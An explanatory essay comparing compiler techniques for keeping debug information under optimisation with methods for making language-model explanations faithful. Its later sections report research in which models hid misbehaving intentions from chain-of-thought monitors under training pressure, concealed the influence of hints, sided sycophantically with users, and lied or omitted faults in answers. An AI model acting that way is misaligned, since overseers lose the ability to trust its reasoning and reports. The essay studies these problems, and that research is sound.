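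Repairs mainly take developers' time. In Assaiante and Di Luna's tests, finding the responsible pass took an average of 20 minutes per program for GCC and 4 minutes for Clang. Shrinking the program to a small example usually took another hour on 20 processor cores, and someone still had to write the repair. Some faults may also need a change to DWARF. In one case, GCC deleted a call to a function that only returns 0 and failed to record the result. GCC's developers discussed extending DWARF so that a debugger could run such a function itself.

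### Switching off the worst passes

Developers can also keep more debug information by optimising less, which is the purpose of `-Og`. Assaiante and colleagues ranked optimisation passes by DebugTuner's combined score for variables and lines, then switched off the worst three, five, seven or nine. They always kept the inliner because it makes programs much faster.

*Constructing Debug-Friendly Optimization Pipelines from Individual Pass Evaluation* gives the results for Clang, with speed measured on SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of test programs:

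| Passes switched off | `-O1`: debug information | `-O1`: speed | `-O3`: debug information | `-O3`: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +10.0% | −3.6% | +7.0% | −0.8% |
| 5 | +12.8% | −4.7% | +15.8% | −6.6% |
| 7 | +19.7% | −12.2% | +16.1% | −6.6% |
| 9 | +23.2% | −18.6% | +22.8% | −15.2% |

The performance loss is small for the first few optimisation passes given up and large for the last few. The gains in debug-information accuracy start from a low baseline. In a later test at `-O1`, switching off five passes raised the overall score from 0.51 to 0.58, where 1 would match an unoptimised build.

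The ranking also treats each pass separately, although some passes mainly prepare the code for others. A developer who replied to the results pointed out that switching off such a pass weakens later optimisations. Another suggested recalculating the ranking after removing each pass. Assaiante said this was feasible for debug information, but that measuring speed at every step would take much more work.

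Since version 20, Clang's `-Og` has used a different method. It makes the program keep variables' values for longer, so that fewer of them disappear when the compiler reuses a register. One of LLVM's developers had found this much more efficient than switching off passes. Assaiante's later tests, on a development version of Clang 23, allow a comparison:

| Change | `-O1`: debug information | `-O1`: speed | `-O2`: debug information | `-O2`: speed |
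|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep variables for longer | +10.5% | −2.1% | +11.6% | −7.8% |
| Switch off three passes | +10.7% | −1.9% | +14.6% | −3.5% |
| Do both | +20.3% | −4.1% | +25.1% | −9.1% |

Keeping variables for longer and switching off passes work about equally well at `-O1`, but switching off passes is clearly better at `-O2`. The two methods work well together because they mostly restore different things. At `-O1`, keeping variables for longer raised the share of variables a debugger could show from 81% to 88% but barely changed the share of lines. Switching off three passes raised the share of lines from 64% to 69%.

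Assaiante and colleagues also found GCC settings that produce better debug information and faster code than `-Og`. Part of the trade-off between the two therefore comes from a poor choice of optimisation passes and can be avoided.

### A better mapping and a faster program

More accurate debug information can even make a program faster. AutoFDO, a profile-guided optimisation system, samples a running program, so it depends on accurate line tables.

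Assaiante and colleagues switched off selected passes only in the build they used for profiling. That build gave AutoFDO a better mapping from machine code to source, so the final optimised program, compiled with those passes on, ran faster.

An old measurement suggests how much faster programs could run with better debug information. In *LLVM AutoFDO status*, a 2015 message to LLVM's developers, one of AutoFDO's developers reported that compiling Clang with AutoFDO made it about 10% faster than an ordinary `-O3` build. Profile-guided optimisation that used a special build to count how often each part runs, instead of sampling, made Clang about 20% faster. The developer attributed the difference mainly to lost and inaccurate debug information.

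### Switching to unoptimised code on demand

A program compiled with `-Og` is slower every time it runs, even if nobody debugs it. Dynamic deoptimisation, which Hölzle, Chambers and Ungar described in 1992, slows the program only when a developer needs to inspect it. The program runs in its optimised form until a debugger attaches, then continues to the next safe point, such as a function call or the end of a loop iteration. There, the system works out the values of the source variables, passes them to an unoptimised version of the code and continues from the same place.

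Kell and Stinnett point out that the developer then sees only the slow version. That may not matter to someone stepping through a program by hand, but it makes the method useless for measuring where an optimised program spends its time.

Clang now offers a related feature for programs compiled in advance. LLVM's *Dynamic Debugging* describes how it works:

1. Clang compiles the code twice and stores the unoptimised version inside the optimised program's file.
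2. When the developer sets a breakpoint in a function, the debugger overwrites the start of the optimised function with a jump to the unoptimised one.
3. The next call to the function runs the unoptimised version, where lines and variables are easy to follow.
4. Any functions it calls run in their optimised form, unless the developer steps into them.

The switch happens at the start of a function, so there is no need to translate a half-finished optimised state into an unoptimised one. But a thread already inside the function, perhaps in a long loop, may never reach the unoptimised version. The compiler also has to suppress some optimisations that work across functions, because the two versions must be interchangeable.

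Adding the feature to an `-O3` build with debug information makes the executable 2.9 times its original size on average. Compilation takes about 15% more work on average, ranging from under 2% to nearly 40%. The LLVM project gives no figure for how much suppressing optimisations slows the program. Its own debugger, LLDB, does not yet support the feature.

The size was controversial when two developers proposed the feature in *RFC: Dynamic Debugging for C++*. One reply called it a "non-starter" for many large projects. The developer of Live++, a commercial tool with a similar function, objected that programmers need the unoptimised version of less than 5% of their code in a typical session. Several people suggested compiling the unoptimised functions only on request. That would save space, but the compiler and exactly the same source code would have to be available during debugging. The two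 proposers replied that game studios had tried Microsoft's version of the feature and found its overhead acceptable.

### Running a second computation beside the program

Kell and Stinnett propose leaving the optimised program unchanged and running a second computation in the debugger. Today's debug information can already contain residual computation, in the form of formulas the debugger evaluates, but each formula starts from whatever the program still stores when it pauses. The second computation would keep its own values from one pause to the next.

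In the paper's three-line example, `t = f()` reads an input, the next line sets `i` to `t + 1`, and the optimised program may discard both. Suppose the input is the letter A, whose character code is 65. If the second computation also receives 65, it can keep that value and show `i` as 66.

The second computation, which could be the whole unoptimised program, would run only during debugging. The two computations would have to match at least whenever the program received input. A developer who attached the debugger partway through a run might therefore have to wait until the next input for a complete view.

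Kell and Stinnett conclude that this approach removes the trade-off between optimisation and debuggability. This is true of the program's speed when nobody is debugging it. During debugging, the second computation needs processor time and memory, and the debugger has to pass it every input. Nobody had designed a complete system of this kind by 2024, so Kell and Stinnett give no measurements of this overhead.

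Some of the parts needed to keep explanations accurate already exist. Record-and-replay debuggers save a program's external inputs so that they can repeat its run. The Optdbx debugger set hidden breakpoints to save variables just before the program discarded them, but stopping at them slowed the program.

### Watching a different execution

A developer who switches to unoptimised code, or watches a second computation, may be looking at a different execution from the one that went wrong. Kell and Stinnett acknowledge this for loop tiling, which changes the order in which a program visits an array's elements. Showing the original order helps a developer check the program's logic, but it misleads one who wants to know why the program uses the processor's cache poorly, because cache use depends on the order the program actually followed.

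*Debugging Optimized Code Without Being Misled* (1992) makes a more serious point. Optimisation can change what a program does even when the optimiser is correct, so some bugs never appear in the unoptimised version. For example, a function might wait for another part of the program to change a variable:

```c
while (!ready)
    ;
```

C requires programmers to take special precautions when two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, share a variable. Without them, a loop that waits for another thread to change `ready` may run forever, because the optimiser may assume that nothing else changes the variable and make the program read it only once. An unoptimised build normally reads `ready` on every pass, so it leaves the loop when the value changes. If the developer sets a breakpoint in the function containing the loop and restarts the program, dynamic debugging will switch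 to the unoptimised version of that function and the fault will disappear.

The objection is weaker against Kell and Stinnett's proposal, because the optimised program keeps running and the developer can look at either view. Here the second computation would leave the loop while the real program stayed in it, and that difference would be a useful clue. Neither method helps much if the program has already crashed on a customer's computer and nobody recorded its input.

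### Leaving the reasoning text unscored

Language-model developers have methods that partly resemble these compiler strategies, though the comparison is an inference. The nearest equivalent to `-Og` is training a model without scoring its chain of thought. OpenAI aims to do this, and Google's small training runs on reward hacking suggest a reason to.

Leaving the chain of thought unscored also means giving up a way to improve the model. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, call this a "monitorability tax". They found that mild pressure on the chain of thought could make a model more capable and better behaved, but under stronger pressure the model learned to hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave. A developer who can't tell how much pressure is harmful may have to forgo the benefits of mild pressure.

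This policy only partly resembles `-Og`, which reduces the optimisation of the program. The policy does not reduce the optimisation of the answers, so models would still learn to do more reasoning without writing it down. Preventing that might require a less capable model, which would probably be a much greater loss than a program running a few per cent slower.

### Training for faithful explanations

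Training a model to explain itself better is closer to repairing debug information. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts turn a prediction test into a training method. For hints, it works as follows:

1. Give the model a two-option question with a hint, and again without it.
2. Ask another model to read the chain of thought from the first run and predict the answer in the second.
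3. If the prediction is wrong, count the chain as unfaithful and have the original model rewrite it to say that the hint influenced the answer.
4. Keep a rewritten chain only if it leads to the right prediction, allowing up to ten attempts.
5. Train the model to produce the faithful chains and avoid the unfaithful ones, then repeat the process.

If p(good) is the probability the model gives to a faithful chain and its answer, and p(bad) the probability it gives to an unfaithful one, training tries to reduce

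loss = −R log p(good) − 0.4 R log(1 − p(bad))

R adjusts the weight of each example according to whether the text helped or misled the predictor. The full formula also has a small constant to keep the second logarithm stable. The loss encourages the model to reveal when it follows hints but does not discourage it from following them.

To measure the result, Hase and Potts use a score that combines the detection rate with the false-alarm rate:

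score = √(detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

A monitor that detects 50% of the influenced answers and raises false alarms on 10% of the others scores 67%. If every explanation names the hint as the cause of the answer, the false-alarm rate is 100% and the score is zero.

Training raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law. On the logic questions, detection rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The predictor did no better when it saw only the model's answers, so the improvement came from the text of the explanations.

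In one example, a woman had eaten a doughnut that her husband was saving, and the user suggested that this was morally acceptable. Before training, the model agreed and argued that the matter was minor. After training, it explained why it would normally call the act unacceptable, then wrote that it would change its answer to match the user's view.

This statement comes before the answer, so it may also help cause the answer. Training could make the explanation true partly by changing the computation to fit it, which a repair to debug information is not allowed to do. A reader would still learn that the user's opinion mattered, but better predictions are only indirect evidence that the explanation describes how the opinion affected the answer.

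### What the training costs and where it fails

Hase and Potts report that accuracy usually falls by one or two percentage points. They suspect that also rewarding correct answers would prevent this, but they did not test it. The other costs depend heavily on the rewriting step. They compared their method with plain reinforcement learning, which generates eight chains for each question and rewards the faithful ones without rewriting any:

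| | With rewriting | Reinforcement learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach a score of 78% | 2 hours | More than 10 hours |
| Score on kinds of hint absent from training | 81% | About 67% |
| Average length of the chain (137 words before training) | 133 words | 187 words |

A more faithful explanation therefore does not have to be longer. A small version of the experiment, which further trains an existing model with 20 billion weights, takes two and a half hours and costs about $6.25, not counting the creation of the original model.

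The method helps much less with hints against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, training raised the score from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one. Hase and Potts connect this to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly.

The training also does little for ordinary changes to a question, such as asking about a different gas or replacing "most" with "least". The predictor's accuracy rose by about two points on the logic questions. On two of the four sets of questions, the improvement came from changes in the model's answers rather than in its explanations. Training on hints did not help with these general changes, nor did training on general changes help with hints. If models need separate training for every type of influence, the total amount of training could be far greater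 than the small experiment suggests, and it could still miss influences nobody thought to include.

### Admitting faults after the answer

Another approach leaves the answer and its chain of thought alone and trains the model to admit its faults afterwards. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this with a version of GPT-5 in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After answering, the model receives a further request to report whether it followed its instructions. The score for this confession depends only on its honesty and does not affect the score for the answer, so the model gains nothing by hiding a fault.

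When the model had lied in its answer or left out a shortcoming, it often admitted this in the confession. Training made the confessions modestly more honest.

Keeping the two scores separate is like the rule that debug information must not change the machine code. But the separation is less complete, because the same weights produce both texts, so training on one can affect the other. The model also has to generate the extra text, although a developer could request it only for important answers.

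A confession also covers less than an explanation. A model can truthfully report that it ignored an instruction without being able to identify why. Claude would have no fault to confess for sums such as 36 plus 59, since its answer was correct. Its false claim that it carried the 1 would become a fault only if someone asked for a confession about the explanation. The person or model scoring that confession would then need information about how Claude actually added the numbers.

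### Asking for the task again

A user can also ask the model to repeat the task with every step written out. This needs no training and, like dynamic deoptimisation, requires no extra computation until someone wants an explanation. If a short answer takes 200 tokens and the detailed version takes 2,000, repeating every task would multiply the number of generated tokens by 11, but repeating one task in a hundred would add only 10%.

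A longer explanation doesn't necessarily reveal more about what caused an answer. Hase and Potts asked Qwen3-235B for an exhaustive account of its reasoning and told it how they would test its explanations. The best of these prompts scored 25 points lower than their training method. With GPT-OSS-120B, they raised a setting that makes the model reason for longer. The score barely changed, and the best setting was 35 points behind training. The prompts applied to a model's first attempt at a question, but the results show that asking for more detail is a poor substitute for training.

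The objection to watching unoptimised code applies even more strongly to having a model repeat a task step by step, because doing so can change the answer. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, writing out the steps raised accuracy on algebra problems and lowered it on a passage-completion task. If the second answer differs from the first, the written steps explain a different result. Even if the answers match, the model may have reached them in different ways. For example, Claude may carry the 1 when it adds 36 and 59 step by step, although it did not when it first answered. Its explanation would then be accurate only for the second calculation.

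Asking in the same conversation creates another problem, because the earlier answer is in the model's context and the model can work backwards from it. Starting a new conversation avoids this but makes it easier for the model to reach its answer in a different way.

The second run can even remove the influence the user wants to find, just as the fault in the `ready` loop disappears when someone looks for it. Suppose a model choosing quickly between suppliers A and B recommends A 80% of the time when the prompt mentions the director's preference and 30% of the time when it doesn't. When the model writes out every step, the figures are 45% and 40%. A completely faithful account of the detailed run would give the director's preference little weight, although that preference had a large effect on the quick answer.

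A detailed rerun is still a good way to check whether an answer is right, although it lacks the authority of an unoptimised build.

A researcher with the weights can replay the first attempt by feeding the original prompt and response back through the model. The response already records every token the model chose, so the replay does not need to repeat the same random choices. It reproduces the original activations, apart from small rounding differences, and takes about as much compute as processing the text once. Replaying the attempt is closer to using a record-and-replay debugger than asking for a new answer is, but the researcher still has to interpret the activations.
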